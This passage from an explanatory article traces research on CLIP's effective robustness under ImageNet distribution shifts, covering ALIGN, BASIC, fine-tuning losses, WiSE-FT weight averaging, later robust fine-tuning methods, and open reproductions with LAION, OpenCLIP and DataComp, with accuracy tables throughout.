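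## Why it was read as a new route to robustness, and what fine-tuning showed

CLIP's scores on the shifted test sets attracted attention partly because there was a simple reason to expect them. An ImageNet classifier learns whatever helps it label ImageNet's photographs, including patterns that hold only there. If most of ImageNet's photographs of some fish show an angler holding it, a classifier can label many of them correctly by detecting fingers, but it will then do badly on a drawing of the same fish. Zero-shot CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so Radford and colleagues argued that it shouldn't be able to exploit patterns found only in them, and that it was reasonable to expect much higher effective robustness.

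This was persuasive because earlier attempts had fallen short. In the 2020 survey by Taori and colleagues, no robustness intervention had given a consistent gain across natural shifts, and nearly all the models had trained on ImageNet at some stage. CLIP had not, and it was far above the trend. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes zero-shot CLIP as the first method to achieve substantial effective robustness consistently across the main ImageNet shifts. These results suggested, but did not show, that training on ImageNet had limited the other models' robustness.

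Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns if its own training data and the test images share them. If cows stand on grass in most web photographs and in most test photographs, CLIP can use the grass as a clue, and the test won't reveal it. They also say their comparison doesn't show that training on ImageNet causes the robustness gap. CLIP had a much larger and more varied training set than the ResNet-101 it was compared with, and it learned from text. Either difference might make a model robust even if it were then trained on ImageNet.

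### ALIGN and BASIC

Two Google models soon showed that the result was not peculiar to OpenAI's model or its private data. In February 2021, a month after CLIP's release, *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) introduced ALIGN, which has the same basic design as CLIP but a convolutional image encoder and a larger, less carefully filtered collection of web images and text. In November, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, presented BASIC, which trained on 6.6 billion pairs, about 16 times as many as CLIP. They also give scores for all three models on the same tests:

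| Test set | CLIP (%) | ALIGN (%) | BASIC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 76.2 | 76.4 | 85.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 72.2 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 92.2 | 95.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.7 | 75.0 | 84.1 |

(The BASIC abstract gives 84.3% as the average on five shifted sets, but that figure includes ImageNet itself.)

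ALIGN nearly replicates CLIP's result. The two models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet and the same accuracy on ImageNetV2, and ALIGN is somewhat more accurate on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of ImageNet classes.

BASIC showed that a highly accurate classifier could also have large effective robustness, which CLIP and ALIGN could not show because their ImageNet accuracy was much lower. BASIC reached 85.7% on ImageNet, close to the best networks that had trained on it. Google's EfficientNet-L2 scores about 88% on ImageNet but only 74.9% on ImageNet-R, where BASIC scores 95.7% and so makes about a sixth as many mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the two are nearly equal, with 84.9% for EfficientNet-L2 and 85.6% for BASIC, as one would expect if much of CLIP's lead there came from how the set's images were selected.

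Pham and colleagues fitted a curve through the zero-shot models and extended it to higher accuracies. The extended curve reaches equal accuracy on ImageNet and the shifted sets at about 91%, and they took this to predict that a zero-shot model at that level would have ideal robustness. The 91% figure means less than it seems to, because three of the five shifted sets have fewer classes than ImageNet and are easier in that respect.

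All three models learned from images paired with text, and all three results came from zero-shot use. The results suggested that the training, the zero-shot use, or both explained the robustness, but they couldn't show which. BASIC was also a less pure case of learning from language than CLIP. Its image encoder was first trained as an ordinary classifier on JFT, Google's internal dataset, which by then had 5 billion labelled images and about 29,000 classes. In the later stage, the "text" for those images was just their class names joined by "and".

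In a side experiment, Pham and colleagues compared smaller models whose image encoders had learned from JFT's labels with models trained on image-text pairs from the start. Both had about the same zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, and they concluded that the choice of dataset mattered far more than the training objective. They measured only ImageNet accuracy, so the comparison is at most weak evidence about robustness.

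### A new classifier on CLIP's frozen features

If avoiding ImageNet made CLIP robust, training it on ImageNet should make it less robust. Radford and colleagues tested this with a linear probe. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using ImageNet's labelled training photographs. This in effect replaced the 1,000 class vectors derived from text with 1,000 learned from photographs.

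ImageNet accuracy rose 9.2 points, from 76.2% to 85.4%, matching the best published result of 2018, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Radford and colleagues found this surprising because the field had taken roughly three years to make a gain of that size.

The average combines gains and losses on different test sets. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose from 70.1% to 75.9%. It hardly changed on the two video sets and fell on the other four, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The only clear improvement was on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection procedure. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the gains from training on ImageNet are mostly on images very similar to ImageNet's.

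Even on ImageNetV2, the probe lost nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the coefficients of a trend line for this test set, which in the notation used earlier are w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896. For zero-shot CLIP,

$$\beta(0.762) = \text{expit}(0.9225 \times 1.164 - 0.4896) \approx 0.642,$$

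so its 70.1% is 5.9 points above the trend. For the probe, the same formula gives 75.8%, and the measured 75.9% is almost exactly on it. The probe gained 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but an ordinary classifier that improved as much on ImageNet would have gained 11.6.

Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled photographs per class, and compared them with the zero-shot classifier and the full probe, which used the whole training set. Effective robustness fell as the number of examples and ImageNet accuracy rose, and it was mostly gone in the full probe.

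The most informative comparison is with the classifier trained on 16 examples per class, about 1% of the ImageNet training set. It has the same ImageNet accuracy as zero-shot CLIP but is less robust. Both use the same image encoder, so the difference must come from the class vectors. A vector computed from 16 photographs of a lemon presumably reflects whatever those photographs share, including backgrounds and lighting, while a vector computed from text about lemons does not depend on those photographs.

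A probe also changes the type of classifier, which might affect robustness for reasons unrelated to ImageNet. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing to classify through BASIC's text encoder. They extended the model's original contrastive training to 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of ImageNet's labelled images, using the class names as text. More ImageNet data again raised accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it on most of the shifted sets. In the worst case, accuracy rose 3 points on ImageNet and fell 8.3 points on ImageNet-R. The exception was ImageNetV2, where accuracy stayed level for the largest model and rose slightly for the medium one.

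Ordinary overfitting to a small dataset doesn't explain this pattern well, because overfitting should ease as the dataset grows, but the losses got worse. Pham and colleagues still warn that they observed a correlation and did not establish that ImageNet's labels cause the loss.

### How effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

Several groups before OpenAI had trained networks on hundreds of millions of images, but they usually tested and released the networks only after fine-tuning them, which means training their weights further, on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues encouraged these groups to test their models before fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues at Google reported such a test in June 2021.

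They used versions of Big Transfer (BiT), a family of ResNets, that were trained on JFT's class labels and had no text encoder. JFT's classes differ from ImageNet's, so they matched similar classes across the two datasets. This let them test a JFT network on ImageNet without any ImageNet training, much as one tests CLIP. The network's ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about the same.

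This result comes from one network on one shifted set, the mildest of them. It is still a serious problem for the idea that language supervision is necessary, because the network learned from a fixed list of labels. Andreassen and colleagues concluded that zero-shot use plays a significant role in CLIP's effective robustness. The large pretraining set is an equally good explanation, because the JFT network and CLIP share that as well as zero-shot use.

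The team then fine-tuned JFT networks on ImageNet and tested them after every pass through the data. Their effective robustness rose, peaked partway through, and then declined. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the pretrained networks returned to the trend line by the end. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, one of these networks kept some effective robustness to the end, which fits the 2020 survey's finding that pretraining on extra data helps more on those sets.

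The networks' accuracy on both tests kept rising while their effective robustness fell, because accuracy on the shifted images rose more slowly than the trend predicted. Stopping training at the peak of effective robustness would have given a model with lower accuracy on both tests.

Andreassen and colleagues found the same rise and fall in networks pretrained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and several ResNets. They fine-tuned the networks on the small images of CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a replication of the CIFAR-10 test set. The networks rose above the CIFAR-10 trend during fine-tuning and returned towards it by the end. Larger and more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks. JFT gave a higher peak than the 21,000-class ImageNet, which gave a higher peak than the standard ImageNet. Adding a round of training on the standard ImageNet between the 21,000-class version and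 CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

At their peak, the networks also made different mistakes from standard models. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every standard model in the comparison. The best JFT network classified 237 of these correctly (about 10%), and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 classes, and the team saw no pattern in them. The team also counted, for pairs of models, how often the less accurate model was right where the more accurate one was wrong. This was unusually common for zero-shot CLIP and for the JFT network at its peak. After full fine-tuning, the JFT network resembled a standard model on this measure. Standard models seem to share a ranking of which images are difficult, and the models above the line don't fully follow it.

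Andreassen and colleagues tested whether the decline came from forgetting, since a network that trains on a new task often loses what it learned on the old one. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but didn't improve effective robustness. Keeping the old list of classes during fine-tuning didn't help either. Fine-tuning on only the hardest examples raised effective robustness but prevented the network from reaching full accuracy. In mid-2021, nobody had a way to combine high effective robustness with the accuracy that fine-tuning provides.

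### WiSE-FT: averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a remarkably simple partial solution later that year, which they called WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". It starts with the zero-shot model, including the classifier made from text, and fine-tunes it on ImageNet in the usual way. It then averages the weights from before and after, number by number:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

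An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when there is no particular reason to choose another value. The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run. These are their results for CLIP's best model, where "end-to-end" means that fine-tuning changed all the weights:

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Linear probe (%) | End-to-end fine-tuning (%) | WiSE-FT, end-to-end, α = 0.5 (%) |
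|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

End-to-end fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the shifts more than the probe does. It scores 12.3 points below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A and 9.2 below it on ImageNet-R, while its ImageNet accuracy is only one point above the probe's. WiSE-FT improves on the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points on the average of the five shifts and by 0.6 points on ImageNet, and it beats the zero-shot model on ImageNet and all five shifts.

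It is easiest to see why averaging helps when only the final linear layer differs. Let g(x) be the image features and W₀ and W₁ the two sets of class vectors. Then

$$g(x)^\top\left[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\right] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1,$$

so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a sketch of a lemon the zero-shot model gives "lemon" 5 and "tennis ball" 2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 3.5 and 4. The fine-tuned model is wrong, but only just, and the average is 4.25 to 3 for "lemon".

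Averaging the two models works only if each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model had larger margins between its top two scores on the shifted images, while the fine-tuned classifier had larger margins on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often than the fine-tuned classifier's on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

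When all the layers differ, the algebra no longer applies, because a deep network isn't linear in its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights produces a network that does no better than guessing. But WiSE-FT's two networks share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues connect this with earlier observations of networks that share part of their training, but they leave the full explanation open.

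How much robustness CLIP loses in fine-tuning depends heavily on the settings. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. ImageNet accuracy alone was therefore not enough to tell which of the two models was more robust. Any single figure for the robustness lost depends partly on the settings used.

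WiSE-FT also works for models other than CLIP. It raised BASIC's average accuracy under shift by more than 7 points over the fine-tuned version. For a vision transformer trained on JFT's labels without any text, it added 2.2 points at nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so a model can apparently have zero-shot ability worth keeping without image-text training.

### Robust fine-tuning by 2026

Researchers then developed many gentler methods for fine-tuning CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model, and adds a new one, SAE-FT. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to express each image embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as a ladder or red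 paint. During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalises the model for using features that the original model didn't use for the same image, but the model can still change how strongly it weighs the features the original did use.

| Method (CLIP ViT-B/16) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Mean of four shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
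| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 60.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| Simple distance penalty | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 |

On these shifts, five years of work have added 0.2 points to WiSE-FT's average, though ImageNet accuracy is 1.2 points higher. The "simple distance penalty" is especially telling. It adds to the training objective the squared distance between an image's new embedding and its original one,

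$$\lambda\,\lVert r_{\text{fine-tuned}} - r_{\text{zero-shot}} \rVert^2,$$

and does almost exactly as well as the autoencoder. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement over such penalties is marginal and put more weight on being able to see which features change.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moves the embeddings. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry, the ordinary fine-tuned model scores 0.40 against the original, WiSE-FT scores 0.83, and the model with the distance penalty scores 1.00 after rounding. The model with the distance penalty also has higher ImageNet accuracy than the ordinary fine-tuned model, so most of the change from ordinary fine-tuning is unnecessary even for doing well on ImageNet.

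FLYP fine-tunes CLIP with the same contrastive objective as in its original training, using class names as the text. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BASIC in a similar way. FLYP protects accuracy on ImageNet-R no better than standard fine-tuning does.

Staying close to the original model also seems to matter more than making the fine-tuned one simpler. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises a model during fine-tuning if its outputs change in a complicated way along the path from one training image to another. For the same CLIP model, this raised average accuracy on the five shifts from 53.7% to 55.3% and also improved ImageNet accuracy. But accuracy on ImageNet-R was 66.3%, still more than 11 points below the zero-shot model. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights, as in WiSE-FT, improved the trade-off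 further.

Results in these studies still depend on the fine-tuning recipe. For standard fine-tuning of ViT-B/16, *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports the same 81.3% on ImageNet as the table above, but an average of 54.5% instead of 59.1% on the same four shifted sets. Its WiSE-FT model does worse than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, whereas the WiSE-FT model in the table does better on both. The two versions of "standard" fine-tuning differ by more than the best methods differ from each other, so small leads in such comparisons don't mean much.

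WiSE-FT also depends on having a good zero-shot model to average with. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT improved every method tested on DomainNet, which shows objects in several visual styles and where zero-shot CLIP is already strong. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from camera traps where zero-shot CLIP is poor, all the methods did better without it. Morelli and colleagues also found that WiSE-FT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam. For cameras in new places, their scores, averaged over species, were 11.0 for the zero-shot model, 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 30.8 for WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. Wortsman and colleagues had reported a gain of 6.2 points from WiSE-FT on this dataset, but with a much larger CLIP model.

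### Whether avoiding ImageNet is what makes a model robust

The WiSE-FT model in the first fine-tuning table is an equal average of the weights of zero-shot CLIP and a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, and it is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on every shifted test set. Someone who wants the fewest errors on unfamiliar images therefore doesn't need to avoid training on ImageNet, and can do better by using it.

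The claim holds up better if robustness means effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the zero-shot model in that table is 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, the end-to-end model is 0.1 points below it, and WiSE-FT is 1.8 points above it. SAE-FT, which came five years later and uses the smaller CLIP model, is 1.5 points above the line, compared with 6.5 for the zero-shot model it started from. Points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, which explains some of the difference but not most of it. WiSE-FT and its successors have solved the practical problem fairly well on these test sets, but they haven't kept CLIP as far above the trend as it was before fine-tuning. Researchers later asked how much of WiSE-FT's advantage remains when ImageNet is not the only reference test.

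Effective robustness can fall for two reasons, and the original argument explains only one of them. A model may start to rely on patterns peculiar to ImageNet and make new mistakes elsewhere. The linear probe's loss of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R looks like a case of this, because the probe kept the same features and changed only the class vectors. A model may also improve on ImageNet in ways that carry over only partly, without getting worse at anything, as the probe did on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score, so it falls in both cases, though only the first makes the model less useful on those images.

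The absence of ImageNet training also can't explain where the ability came from, since a model has to learn to recognise a sketched banana from some data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks that had first trained on ImageNet rose above the CIFAR-10 trend, unlike those trained only on CIFAR-10. ImageNet is narrow compared with the web but broad compared with CIFAR-10, and it had opposite effects in the two settings. The breadth of the pretraining data is therefore a more likely source of the advantage than anything harmful about ImageNet. The JFT results suggest that the data don't have to include language. Researchers tested this under controlled conditions from 2022 onwards.

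## Reproductions with open data and newer models, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training data, so outside researchers could rerun the robustness tests but could not train another model on the same images. They therefore could not rule out that CLIP's effective robustness came from something peculiar to that dataset. Google's ALIGN and BASIC gave similar results, but Google released neither the models nor their data.

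According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for images whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The full dataset has 400 million pairs, an average of 800 per query, so the limit mostly affected queries for very common subjects. Although this outline of the method is public, OpenAI still has not released the dataset, and most replications use LAION, an open substitute.

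### LAION and OpenCLIP

Replicating CLIP required hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, training code and a lot of computing power. The public datasets of early 2021 were far too small. Conceptual 12M (CC12M) had 12 million pairs, and OpenAI had found only 15 million usable pairs among the 100 million items in the Flickr collection YFCC100M. Late that year, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) released LAION-400M, a community-built dataset of about 400 million pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) followed with LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pairs. Its 2.3 billion pairs with English text are known as LAION-2B.

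The LAION team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the description that a browser shows when it can't load a picture. They dropped images with fewer than five characters of text and files under 5 kilobytes. Then they ran each remaining pair through OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model and discarded English pairs whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.28. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. For LAION-400M the threshold was 0.3, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

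LAION isn't fully independent of OpenAI. Its images come from a public source, but LAION used an OpenAI model to filter them, which may have favoured images that the model already handled well. The later DataComp project trained a model without this filter, which makes it possible to check how much the filter matters.

Schuhmann and colleagues trained the same vision transformers as OpenAI using OpenCLIP, an open-source program for training models like CLIP. They used 128 to 400 graphics processors at a time, and much of the computing power came from JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer. In the model names, B, L, H and g stand for increasing sizes and the number is the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/32 is the smallest model and has the largest patches.

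### The same ImageNet accuracy with different strengths

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, give scores for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and the LAION-400M version on ImageNet and all five shifted sets:

| Test set | OpenAI (%) | LAION-400M (%) | LAION's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 63.4 | 62.9 | −0.4 |
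| ImageNetV2 | 56.0 | 55.1 | −0.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 | 49.4 | +7.1 |
| ObjectNet | 44.1 | 43.9 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2 | 73.5 | +4.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4 | 21.6 | −9.8 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 48.6 | 48.7 | +0.1 |

The main result of 2021 replicates. On ImageNetV2, OpenAI's model scores 5.5 points above the trend line for ordinary classifiers used earlier, and the LAION model scores 5.2 points above it. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) fits a line for average accuracy on all five sets to the ImageNet-trained models from Taori and colleagues' survey, with w = 0.76 and b = −1.49 in the notation used earlier. By this line, an ordinary classifier with 63% accuracy on ImageNet should average about 25% on the five sets. Both CLIP models average almost 49%, an effective robustness of about 23 points for each.

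The LAION model is much better at classifying sketches, while OpenAI's model gets almost 50% more of the ImageNet-A photographs right. These differences happen to cancel in the average, so the two models look equally robust by that measure. Someone choosing a model to sort drawings would want the LAION one, but couldn't tell that from either the average or the ImageNet score.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for gaps of this size. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, which gives a standard error of about half a point on each score. Retraining the same network also changes the results slightly, but when Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 twice on LAION-400M for *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), the ImageNet scores were 63.3% and 63.7%. They didn't report the same check for the shifted sets. They also found that changing the batch size, the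 main difference between the two training recipes, altered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The training images are therefore the most likely cause, and in 2022 researchers began directly testing how the effects of training sets differ.

The pattern changes with model size. Schuhmann and colleagues compared three sizes, though without ImageNet-A:

| LAION-400M's lead over OpenAI (points) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
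|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | −0.4 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −4.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +7.1 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
| ObjectNet | −0.3 | −3.8 | −9.1 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.0 | +0.2 | −3.2 |

They concluded that the LAION models match OpenAI's in overall robustness. This is fair for ViT-B/32 but overstates the robustness of ViT-L/14, which trails OpenAI's model by 9.1 points on ObjectNet and leads on none of the datasets. This is partly because it is also less accurate on ImageNet. Training ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B instead narrows the ImageNet gap to about 0.3 points, and the results are again mixed, with the LAION model 3.7 points ahead on sketches and 3.6 behind on ObjectNet.

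Some of these differences remain after fine-tuning. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned the OpenAI and LAION-2B versions of ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, to 87.9% and 87.3% accuracy. The LAION version was still 2.2 points better on ImageNet-Sketch and 11.9 points worse on ImageNet-A.

### What happens as models grow

With open data, researchers could also vary the scale of training. Cherti and colleagues trained 29 models using three LAION datasets of 80 million, 400 million and about 2 billion image-text pairs. Each model was trained on 3, 13 or 34 billion examples in total, repeating the data as needed. The study took more than a million GPU-hours.

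"Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning" fits the results with a power law, E = βC^α, where E is the error rate, C is the computing power used in training and β is a constant. For the LAION models, α was −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on the shifted sets, so ten times the computing power reduces errors by about 22% and 26% respectively. For OpenAI's models, α was −0.16 and −0.24, so the same increase reduces errors by about 31% and 42%. OpenAI's models seem to gain more from scale, particularly under shift, but their fit uses only three vision transformers, and nobody outside the company can add more.

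The law was reasonably accurate at least once. It predicted 79.1% on ImageNet for a ViT-g/14 that had processed 34 billion examples in training, and such a model later scored 78.5%.

The table shows four LAION-2B models that each processed 34 billion examples during training. The scores are from Cherti and colleagues. The last two rows are derived from the published trend lines.

| Test set | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
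|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (%) | 66.5 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ImageNetV2 (%) | 58.2 | 62.3 | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (%) | 53.7 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| ObjectNet (%) | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 76.5 | 80.6 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-A (%) | 25.4 | 38.2 | 53.9 | 59.2 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets (%) | 52.5 | 58.7 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Effective robustness, five-set mean (points) | 25 | 28 | 33 | 34 |
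| Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 (points) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Effective robustness rises by about 9 points from the smallest model to the largest on the five-set average, but doesn't rise at all on ImageNetV2 (last two rows).

ImageNet-A and ObjectNet account for most of the discrepancy. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, accuracy rises by 12.7 to 12.9 points on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, only slightly more than on ImageNet, but by 20.9 points on ObjectNet and 33.8 on ImageNet-A. However, the trend on ImageNet-A bends, and ordinary classifiers beyond the bend improve even faster than these models do. A single smooth line through a five-set average can't represent the bend, so the rise in the average is weak evidence that scale makes a model more robust at a given ImageNet accuracy. The flat ImageNetV2 row also agrees with *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive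 Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), which found that changing only the training set's size leaves effective robustness unchanged.

More data also helps only if the model trains for long enough. After 13 billion examples, a ViT-B/32 averaged 49.0% on the shifted sets with LAION-400M and 48.8% with LAION-2B. After 34 billion, the averages were 50.1% and 52.5%. A small dataset reduced accuracy most for the larger ViT-L/14. After 34 billion examples, it averaged 54.2% when trained on 80 million pairs and 67.6% when trained on LAION-2B.

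### DataComp and the choice of images

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a contest to build better training datasets in which the model, training code and computing budget are fixed, whereas contests usually fix the dataset and compare models. Participants choose from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs drawn from Common Crawl, from which the organisers removed near-copies of test images. At the largest of four scales, participants train a ViT-L/14 on 12.8 billion examples, about as many as OpenAI used for its own ViT-L/14.

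| Filter (largest scale) | Pairs kept | ImageNet (%) | Mean of six shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 61.2 |
| LAION-2B's filter | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.7 |
| Best 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| Best 30% by CLIP similarity that also resemble ImageNet images | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 67.9 |

The last filter keeps about a ninth of the pool, a subset called DataComp-1B. Training on this subset produces the best model, which beats OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet by 3.7 points with the same amount of compute.

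The first row helps answer the earlier concern about LAION, because no CLIP similarity threshold selected this model's training pairs, although Gadre and colleagues did use CLIP features to remove sexually explicit images. The model's 61.2% average includes a sixth set, ImageNet-O, which tests whether models notice objects outside ImageNet's classes, so it isn't directly comparable with the five-set averages above. But even if the model scored 100% on ImageNet-O, it must have averaged 53% on the other five. An ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy should average about 32% on those five. An open model can therefore be at least 21 points above the trend without OpenAI's model having selected its training pairs.

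Better filtering improved accuracy on ImageNet and the shifted sets about equally. Between the first and last rows, ImageNet accuracy rises 6.9 points and shifted accuracy 6.7. The trend for ImageNet-trained classifiers predicts a rise of about 6.5 points on the shifted sets for a 6.9-point gain on ImageNet, so effective robustness hardly changed. Models trained on the unfiltered data already had the advantage over ImageNet-trained classifiers.

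The kind of filter makes a small difference, though. At the second-largest scale, Gadre and colleagues compared a filter that selects images resembling ImageNet's training photographs with one that selects text containing ImageNet class names. Selecting by image gave 57.2% on ImageNet and 45.4% on the shifted sets, compared with 56.1% and 46.5% when selecting by text. Text containing the word "banana" can accompany a cartoon, which the image filter tends to exclude because it doesn't look like ImageNet's photographs. Both differences are only about one percentage point, so the result is only suggestive.

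### Tests across many models

Several groups have since repeated the robustness measurement on large collections of released models. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with the standard classifiers in Taori and colleagues' survey and found that CLIP had higher effective robustness on each of seven natural shifts. Crabbé and colleagues covered 39 models with five network designs, including zero-shot CLIP models trained on six different datasets, fine-tuned versions and ordinary classifiers. The table shows the range with a selection of these models. Its last column is calculated from their rounded accuracies and trend line, so it could be off by about a point.

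| Network | Training data | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary classifier | ImageNet labels | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary classifier | ImageNet labels | 80 | 41 | 2 |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot CLIP | ImageNet photographs with their web titles | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot CLIP | YFCC-15M | 32 | 18 | 7 |
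| ResNet-50, zero-shot CLIP | CC12M | 36 | 27 | 14 |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot CLIP | OpenAI | 60 | 44 | 21 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot CLIP | LAION-2B | 74 | 66 | 33 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot CLIP | OpenAI | 75 | 72 | 38 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot CLIP | DataComp | 79 | 76 | 38 |

The model in the third row is the most important exception to the 2021 result. Like CLIP, it learned by matching images to text and classifies zero-shot. But it was trained on ImageNet's own images, paired with the titles they had on the web, and it has no effective robustness. Two more versions, with descriptions and then tags added to the titles, are also within a point of the trend. CLIP's training method is therefore not enough to produce the advantage.

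The advantage also does not require hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. The CC12M model trained on 12 million pairs and is about 14 points above the trend, twice as far as the YFCC-15M model, which trained on more. Both are poor classifiers, and the CC12M model's 27% accuracy on the shifted sets is no reason to choose it over an ordinary ResNet-50.

CoCa, which learns to write captions as well as match them to images, had effective robustness close to that of CLIP models with the same networks and training data. CoCa models trained on LAION-2B had 24 points of effective robustness with a ViT-B/32 and 34 with a ViT-L/14.

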